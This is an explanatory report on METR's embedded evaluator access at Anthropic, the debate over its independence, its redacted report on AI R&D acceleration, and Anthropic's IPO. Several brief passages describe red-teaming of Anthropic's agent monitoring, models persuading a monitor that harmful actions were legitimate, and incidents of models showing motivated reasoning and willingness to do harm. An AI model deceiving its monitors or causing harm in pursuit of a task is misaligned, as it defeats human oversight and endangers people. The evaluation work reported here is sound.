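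METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also helped invent the kind of safety policy that many of them have, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a developer strengthens its safeguards as its models become more capable. In September 2026, METR took part in a briefing for the House science committee on AI systems escaping control, and its president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate about the Hugging Face attack.

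Donations pay for nearly all of this. METR's named donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

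METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text, so METR gets a service for free that other customers pay for.

### What METR had already done at Anthropic

METR's staff had worked on Anthropic's internal systems more than five months before Coxon resigned. One of them spent three weeks attacking part of the company's agent monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR reported this on 26 March 2026.

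METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. For a review published in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. Anthropic also joined Google, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the dangers of the agents these companies use internally.

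METR's May review was much harsher. Anthropic had assessed the risks of automated R&D partly by surveying how people used its models. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and other problems.

By 1 September, a week before the resignation, Anthropic was also planning to have METR independently review two incidents involving Anthropic's models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no separate report on the incidents.

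The resignation therefore did not bring METR into Anthropic, but the extent of METR's access and its freedom to publish changed that autumn. METR's next review, published on 20 October, still followed the old terms because Anthropic had commissioned it before the announcement. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have blocked that review or cut any part of it. METR said that Anthropic cut nothing and that their discussions before publication did not change the review's conclusions.

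In its October review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. One benchmark, meant to show whether a model could hide its actions from Anthropic's monitoring, missed some obvious tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models used these tactics in later incidents.

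METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and how the monitoring systems responded. This evidence led METR to believe that the monitoring was weaker, and some risks of sabotaged safety research higher, than an outsider would conclude from the public version. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the omitted pieces of information.

### The terms announced on 15 October

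Anthropic gave the six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

A few categories of information remain closed, including customer data, communications protected by attorney-client privilege and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak something by accident, and because a model's design seldom matters much to a risk assessment. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit internal approval. The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached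 nothing sensitive.

The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR must keep them separate from its other staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic stressed that the arrangement was not a way for other organisations to obtain information about it or its customers, so the contract is at least partly meant to protect Anthropic from METR.

METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. In return, METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed content. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*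 (Сизов, 2026) quotes this wording from Anthropic's announcement. METR may also say how much access and information it actually received.

Under these terms, Anthropic cannot stop METR from announcing that a risk is high, but it may be able to redact the evidence that would convince a sceptical reader. METR's approach to transparency, published the day before the announcement, partly allows for this because METR keeps the right to disclose that a company made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

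Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not only information in the narrow categories, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Information | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only what a narrow study needs, as chosen by Anthropic | Requires Anthropic's approval |
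| Two | More than in tier one | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require certain redactions, and the evaluator can comment on them |
| Three | Close to an employee's access, including to training and working safeguards | As in tier two |

In October, METR was the only evaluator in tier three. Anthropic's other partners were all at an early stage and had less information and weaker rights to publish. The company said it eventually wanted several evaluators in tier three, each publishing its own analysis of important decisions.

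Anthropic has not settled who should pay embedded evaluators. It thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a fund with many contributors, but neither source exists yet. In the meantime, it was discussing trials that METR and other nonprofits would fund themselves. METR would then receive no fee from the company it assesses, but its donors would pay for oversight of one of the world's most valuable private companies.

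Anthropic emphasised that it was admitting evaluators voluntarily. The reported terms do not require Anthropic to give METR access for a minimum period or to replace METR if it leaves. METR can also choose to leave, and its right to describe its access would let it explain at least part of why it left.

### SecureBio, Accenture and Hugging Face

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other organisations already working as evaluators. One of them, SecureBio, which researches biosecurity, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. For an earlier review, published in July, SecureBio had received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic had answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio broadly agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have vetoed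 that review. It said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access after the current review.

The other is Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead tests of Claude models and their safeguards.

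Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic's own definition of independence excludes evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could probably lose the contract without much trouble, so it may well meet that definition. But Accenture, unlike METR, also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to want customers to trust the technology.

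Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

### Gyges's case against METR

The most detailed criticism, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), appeared on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay and before anyone outside knew the terms of METR's access. Its answer was a flat "No".

Gyges was most concerned about personal ties. METR itself had written that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argued that an accountant would have a conflict of interest if they or their managers had lived with or dated the people under audit, and that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

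METR and Anthropic are not known to have answered Gyges directly, but both have policies relevant to the charge. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Readers can be more careful when they know about a conflict, but disclosure does not make a reviewer more willing to embarrass a friend. Anthropic's definition of independence covers shares and dependence but does not mention friendship or family.

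METR has published awkward criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that the friendships have not made it timid. In May it told Anthropic that a central argument about risk did not hold up, and in October that the safety of Anthropic's models owed little to the company's safety work. But METR still agreed in October that the risk was low, so outsiders cannot tell how it would behave if its findings gave Anthropic a reason to hold back a valuable model.

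Gyges also traced METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI. It once funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient. According to Gyges, its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

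Gyges accepted that METR had mostly cut this tie, but pointed to $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had expected the money to reach METR, but conceded that this was impossible to prove. The connection is too indirect to show that Anthropic's investors control METR, and METR has many other donors. It does show how small this field is. Many of the people qualified to judge Anthropic have at some time worked with or taken money from somebody connected to it.

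The free tokens are a more direct link. Gyges argued that an organisation that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not independent. METR replies in effect that it uses them only for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges did not suspect it of reselling them, and a tester needs to run the model it is testing. The tokens would matter most if METR's other research came to depend on them, because a company could then punish criticism by taking them away. Having several suppliers reduces this risk, and with $71 million in new commitments METR could presumably buy some of the tokens it needs.

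Gyges complained that METR had about 35 employees, few of them working directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employed thousands. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, although some of them do other research. Six people cannot watch everything that happens at Anthropic, but they can find out that something is wrong. METR showed this in March, when one person found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring in three weeks. A small team would find it much harder to give an assurance that nothing is wrong, which a pact to slow down would require. Anthropic's answer is to bring in more evaluators and, with Accenture, to pay for more capacity.

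Gyges's last charge, presented as the least important, was that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges argued that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out if they "don't play nice", and wanted a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. The October announcement met this demand only in part, since METR now has a contract and a right to publish but no power to order a change.

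Threatening to expel METR would probably help Anthropic less than Gyges suggests. Amodei had told the industry to admit evaluators, so expelling the first team after a bad report would be humiliating, and METR could say publicly what had happened. It would be easier for Anthropic's staff to answer METR's questions slowly or leave it out of important meetings. METR's best protection against that is its right to describe its access, provided it notices what it is missing.

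Gyges went further and called Amodei's comparison of METR with a bank regulator a malicious lie meant to sabotage regulation. Nothing in the essay establishes that motive. Anthropic later said publicly that its arrangement was voluntary and that governments should help support evaluators, which counts against the claim that it meant to sabotage regulation.

### Expertise and repeatable tests

Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, raised a different problem at the TechCrunch Disrupt technology conference on the day of the announcement. She was speaking about AI evaluation in general rather than about METR's independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports her saying that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are testing, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

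Her example was the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work as an agent. A weaker model with a good harness can outperform a stronger one with a poor harness, so a test of the model alone can miss much of the danger. She added that another researcher might need the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to repeat a test. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

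METR's position inside the company lets its staff examine agents together with the tools and monitoring that Anthropic uses. Anthropic also lists expertise among its requirements for evaluators. Neither the access nor the expertise requirement enables anyone else to repeat METR's work.

On 25 September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, defended a more modest standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement. If an evaluator publishes its evidence and methods, readers can reach their own conclusions. They can also tell which evaluators are competent, so it is harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

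That answers both Gyges and Solaiman well, because it would let readers check whether friendship had softened a report. It works only as far as METR can publish its evidence. Cotra acknowledged that redactions and limited staff make complete transparency impossible. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, for instance, METR explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. In a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December, Anthropic accepted that its redactions in the November assessment made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

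The news coverage contained little outright opposition. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) wrote for eSecurity Planet that the access raised questions about independent oversight and transparency. EconoTimes observed that access alone does not make an evaluation credible and pointed to Anthropic's control over redactions. The French site Clubic was favourable. Its headline for Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, promised that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. This is true of their conclusions, but Anthropic can redact some of their evidence.

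### The comparison with bank examiners and auditors

Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison with banking in October. American regulators keep resident examiners at the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than anyone outside and its failure would hurt the public. Gyges preferred to measure METR against a financial auditor, an accountant who checks a company's published accounts. METR differs from both:

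| | Bank examiner | Auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | A government agency | Independent directors on the company's audit committee | Anthropic, by agreement with METR |
| Who pays | The bank, through compulsory fees to the agency | The company | Mainly METR's donors |
| What they can demand | Any of the bank's books and records | Whatever they need to check the accounts | What Anthropic agreed to share |
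| What the public learns | Very little, unless the agency issues a formal order | The auditor's opinion, which the company cannot edit | METR's findings, minus redactions |
| What follows a bad finding | The agency can order changes, impose fines and remove executives | The company may be unable to sell shares or stay listed | METR can publish, complain or leave |

The evaluator resembles a bank examiner mostly in where they sit. A bank cannot choose its examiner, refuse to show its records or end the examination. Gyges exaggerated by writing that bank regulators will send employees to prison, since that takes a prosecutor and a court. But as Karpf had pointed out, the regulators can impose severe penalties themselves.

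METR does have one advantage over a bank examiner, because it can publish its warnings. Bank examinations are confidential, so the public may learn of a serious problem only when the bank fails. Examiners also do not always use their powers fully. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them. A public warning might have alarmed depositors sooner, which is also why bank regulators keep such warnings private. Anthropic has no depositors who could start a run, so there is less reason to keep its risks secret.

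The rules on auditor independence cover both money and personal relationships. The firm and the staff on the audit may not own shares in the client, and their close relatives may not hold senior financial jobs there. The partner in charge must leave the audit after five years. More generally, auditors must avoid any relationship that would make a reasonable investor doubt their impartiality. In 2016 the accounting firm EY paid $9.3 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over two partners who had become too close to people at companies they audited, one through a friendship and the other through a romance.

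Gyges is therefore right that an auditor with such ties could be in serious trouble. But the comparison with auditors also weakens the complaint about tokens, because the law treats auditors as independent even though they receive large fees from the companies they audit. METR is unusually strict about money by that standard, though it is rather lax about friendships.

An auditor can also damage a listed company by resigning. The company must disclose the resignation and whether the two disagreed, and it cannot go long without audited accounts. If METR left Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic could keep training and selling its models without replacing it.

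Even a fully independent evaluator would lack agreed standards to apply. Auditors check a company's accounts against accepted accounting rules, but Cotra pointed out that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She therefore thought that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature and that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. In September, Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

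According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aimed to have a plan for government support ready by 15 December, covering who funds embedded evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent. A law could give evaluators a right of entry and punish a company for obstructing them, which would remove Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. Such a law would do less to address the personal ties that worried Gyges most, unless the government also chose the evaluators or set rules like those for auditors. Strict rules could disqualify many of the few people who know enough to do the job.

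## METR's first report from inside Anthropic (5 November)

On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's AI models were improving. METR estimated that the models' capabilities were growing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

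### What METR examined

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and, if so, how much of that was due to AI. Amodei had given this acceleration as one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown, but outsiders mostly had to rely on his account. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in their Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that AI companies had been the main source of information about their technology and its risks.

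The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. It began almost four weeks before Coxon resigned and a month before Amodei promised to admit evaluators, so Anthropic cannot have agreed to it in response to either event.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

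*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but still gave METR more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from records and interviews, so any error in Anthropic's benchmark scores could have carried over into METR's results.

### What "1.9 times" means

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. A single benchmark is of little use for measuring progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of its tasks and later ones solve nearly all of them. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. In Epoch's method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

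score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can place models released years apart on one scale.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models climbed this scale before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, they climbed 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

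The figure compares speeds. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, to take a round number, it would now rise by 19. Twelve months at the new rate bring as much progress as 12 × 1.9, or about 23 months, did before. This doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable as a year ago, or that the speed doubles every year. The same calculation shows how much METR's various estimates differ:

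| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | One year's progress, in months at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 | 23 |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | 24; 16 or 36 |

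Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only possible errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, because points on the index have no natural unit. Solving a harder set of tasks represents a large gain in ability only if those tasks are much harder than the last set. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR wrote that most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

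The lower figure for all developers raises a different doubt, and Bot Mutiny gives two explanations for it that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case its later progress would be exaggerated and the true acceleration would be closer to 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

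Including unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR dated each one from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by growth at the old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku model.

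METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. METR said informally that it would not be surprised by a multiple anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a range Mowshowitz incorrectly labels a confidence interval.

The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. Much research is not well specified. A model may run an experiment perfectly but be no help in deciding which experiment is worth running, so progress on the index could overstate progress towards automated AI R&D.

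The index could also understate progress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic described in August. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, which he estimated was about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. He guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work without giving it many general skills. If so, the index did not fully measure the kind of improvement that matters most for building the next model.

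### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, that share of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7.

METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the explanation. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. AI mostly helped people with their research, although staff also described early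 signs of it working more independently in parts of model training.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows how employees could be 12 times faster while models improve only twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

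Cotra divides AI progress into two sources, more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of past progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

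Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for their experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the work if computing power stays the same. Cotra's range of two to three times the pace therefore requires four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more work is needed, and she settles on about ten times as much.

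Ten is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support for either number. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and a different assumption about the importance of computing power would change it a lot. Employees may also be poor judges of their own speed. The calculation still shows that a modest acceleration of the whole company can require a very large acceleration of its employees' work.

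Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, more important than the attack on Hugging Face. She writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks, so readers can check very little of the evidence on whether the acceleration will continue.

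### What Anthropic had told the public in August

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI R&D well before it could automate all of that work. The November study measured that kind of acceleration, and by then Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for it.

According to Cotra's summary of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July, Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities progress, or the company expects them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than more computing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the change under the heading of an updated threshold for automated AI R&D.

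Whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two therefore mattered a great deal when Anthropic described it that month. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's position that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. The wording in the public version of the risk report was "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version that was less confident. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

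The public statement was not false, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.97. The company had also used similar language when it was further from the threshold. METR (2026) recalled in July that Anthropic had put its overall speed-up "well short of" two in the system card for Mythos, the document it published about that model's abilities and risks. Readers of both statements could not have known how close Anthropic now thought it was to the threshold.

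On the same day as its main report, METR published a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November. In the same week, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

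METR's numbers can't settle this disagreement. The central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, but the uncertainty extends well to either side. METR also compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Nobody could measure progress accurately enough to say when it had passed the threshold Anthropic set.

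The public learned of the possible crossing almost four months after 15 July. At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven months. Brinsa sees this delay as the main danger. If each model helps to build the next, oversight has to happen after the company discovers one advance and before it makes the next, and that interval is getting shorter.

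### What Anthropic redacted

METR's report opens with an account of the redactions. A table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

According to Cotra, the redacted material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was now the main cause of the acceleration. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The full report might therefore not have persuaded a sceptic, but it would have let them interpret the evidence themselves. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

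Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, repeated this on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

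The reason is believable, because Anthropic had said in its October announcement that information about compute and training was commercially sensitive, and a study of what makes AI research faster would contain a lot of it. There is also a safety argument for secrecy. If rivals learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace, the whole field might speed up, which Amodei wanted to prevent. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

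Readers can still check some of the benchmark evidence, because anyone who pays for access can test Anthropic's public models and Epoch AI publishes its own version of the index. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Tests of public models are easier to repeat, but they cannot replace the internal scores that Mowshowitz considers decisive evidence against a single jump. Outsiders will have a better test when Anthropic releases more models and they can see whether its scores keep rising at the faster rate.

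### Whether the arrangement worked

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but wrote "so be it" if they were necessary to get the report. The public still learned several things from the report, including the private estimate of 1.97 and that there was a large body of evidence Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Anthropic could have redacted the private figures as non-public information, but it let METR publish them even though they made its August statement look less than candid.

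Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

The main conclusion, however, was a fairly easy test of Anthropic's tolerance. It supported what Amodei had said in September, and McCandlish largely agreed with it. Investors might also welcome rapid progress at a company planning to list later that month. The conclusion did embarrass a chief executive who was calling for a slowdown, as the Associated Press's headline showed, but a finding that cost Anthropic money would be a much harder test.

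The case that the arrangement failed rests on Cotra's standard from September, that outsiders should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement. METR's report gives outsiders unusually good reason to trust its honesty, because it states where evidence is missing. But they still have to trust METR's judgement on both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Even Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, had to take some of her colleagues' reasoning on trust.

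Redactions would do little harm to a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their pace, because an evaluator they both trusted could confirm that each was complying without revealing trade secrets. Redactions are a bigger problem for legislators, who have to decide whether the danger justifies restricting a whole industry, and companies that oppose the restrictions will dispute the evidence. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions in the public version but supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

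### The British committee's request

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons was the first to ask for the full report. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, had listed gaps in how Britain regulates AI, including the lack of statutory powers to gain access to models and of independent verification of companies' safety claims. METR's report, published two weeks earlier, illustrated both gaps.

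On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, asking for the unredacted report by 4 December. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic could instead explain each redaction.

White replied on the day of the deadline and declined to provide either the report or the missing information. White gave one general reason for all the redactions, which was that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, considered them serious and thought it right for the committee to examine them. White called the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

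Byrne replied to White the same day. He accepted a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but not for withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would treat it as confidential. In his view, Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

His second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic had given, because a confidential copy would help other developers only if somebody leaked it. A leak is a real risk, since eleven members of parliament and their staff might have access. The committee could reduce that risk by reading the report under supervision or appointing a technical adviser to inspect it. It can formally demand documents, but would have difficulty enforcing the demand against a company based in California. Anthropic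 is not known to have answered the second letter by 5 December.

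## Anthropic's listing (October to December)

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, two weeks after METR published its report. The IPO raised $93.5 billion, more than any before it, and seven business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The buyers got almost no say in running the company. Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, though its majority is less secure than it looks.

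### Preparations before the resignation

Fortune (2025) reported in early December 2025 that Anthropic was heading towards an IPO. Fiegerman (2026) reported that the company raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential IPO filing on 1 June.

The founders' special voting rights also predate Coxon's resignation. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the plans, who said the extra votes would help insulate Amodei and his co-founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes.

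In the week of the resignation, Nolan reported that trading might start in mid-October at the earliest. It started five weeks after mid-October, but the controversy is not known to have delayed it. By late September, Reuters had seen an early prospectus with about 80 pages on risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity*. The resignation could have changed some of the wording, which readers can check by comparing the June draft with the version investors received.

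### From the S-1 to the first day of trading

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October without a price, a number of shares or full results for the third quarter. It added the results in an amendment on 2 November. Anthropic started its roadshow, the presentations at which a company and its banks pitch the shares to investors, exactly 15 days after publishing the S-1. That is the shortest wait allowed for a company that has filed confidentially.

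When the roadshow opened on 10 November, Anthropic (2026) proposed an offering of 825,000,000 shares at $70 to $78 each. The company would sell 801,351,354 of them, and existing shareholders would sell the rest. At the midpoint of $74, the sale would have raised about $61.1 billion, of which Anthropic would have received $59.3 billion. The banks underwriting the sale would also have an option to buy 15 percent more shares.

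Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, left the terms unchanged. A day later, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, five dollars above the top of the range, and increased the number of shares to 980,000,000. The underwriters then exercised their option in full, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed on 20 November.

| | Proposed, 10 November | Priced, 18 November | Closed, 20 November |
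|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold by Anthropic | 801,351,354 | 956,351,354 | 1,103,351,354 |
| Shares sold by existing holders | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 |
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Total raised | $61.1 billion at $74 | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Anthropic's part, before fees | $59.3 billion at $74 | $79.4 billion | $91.6 billion |

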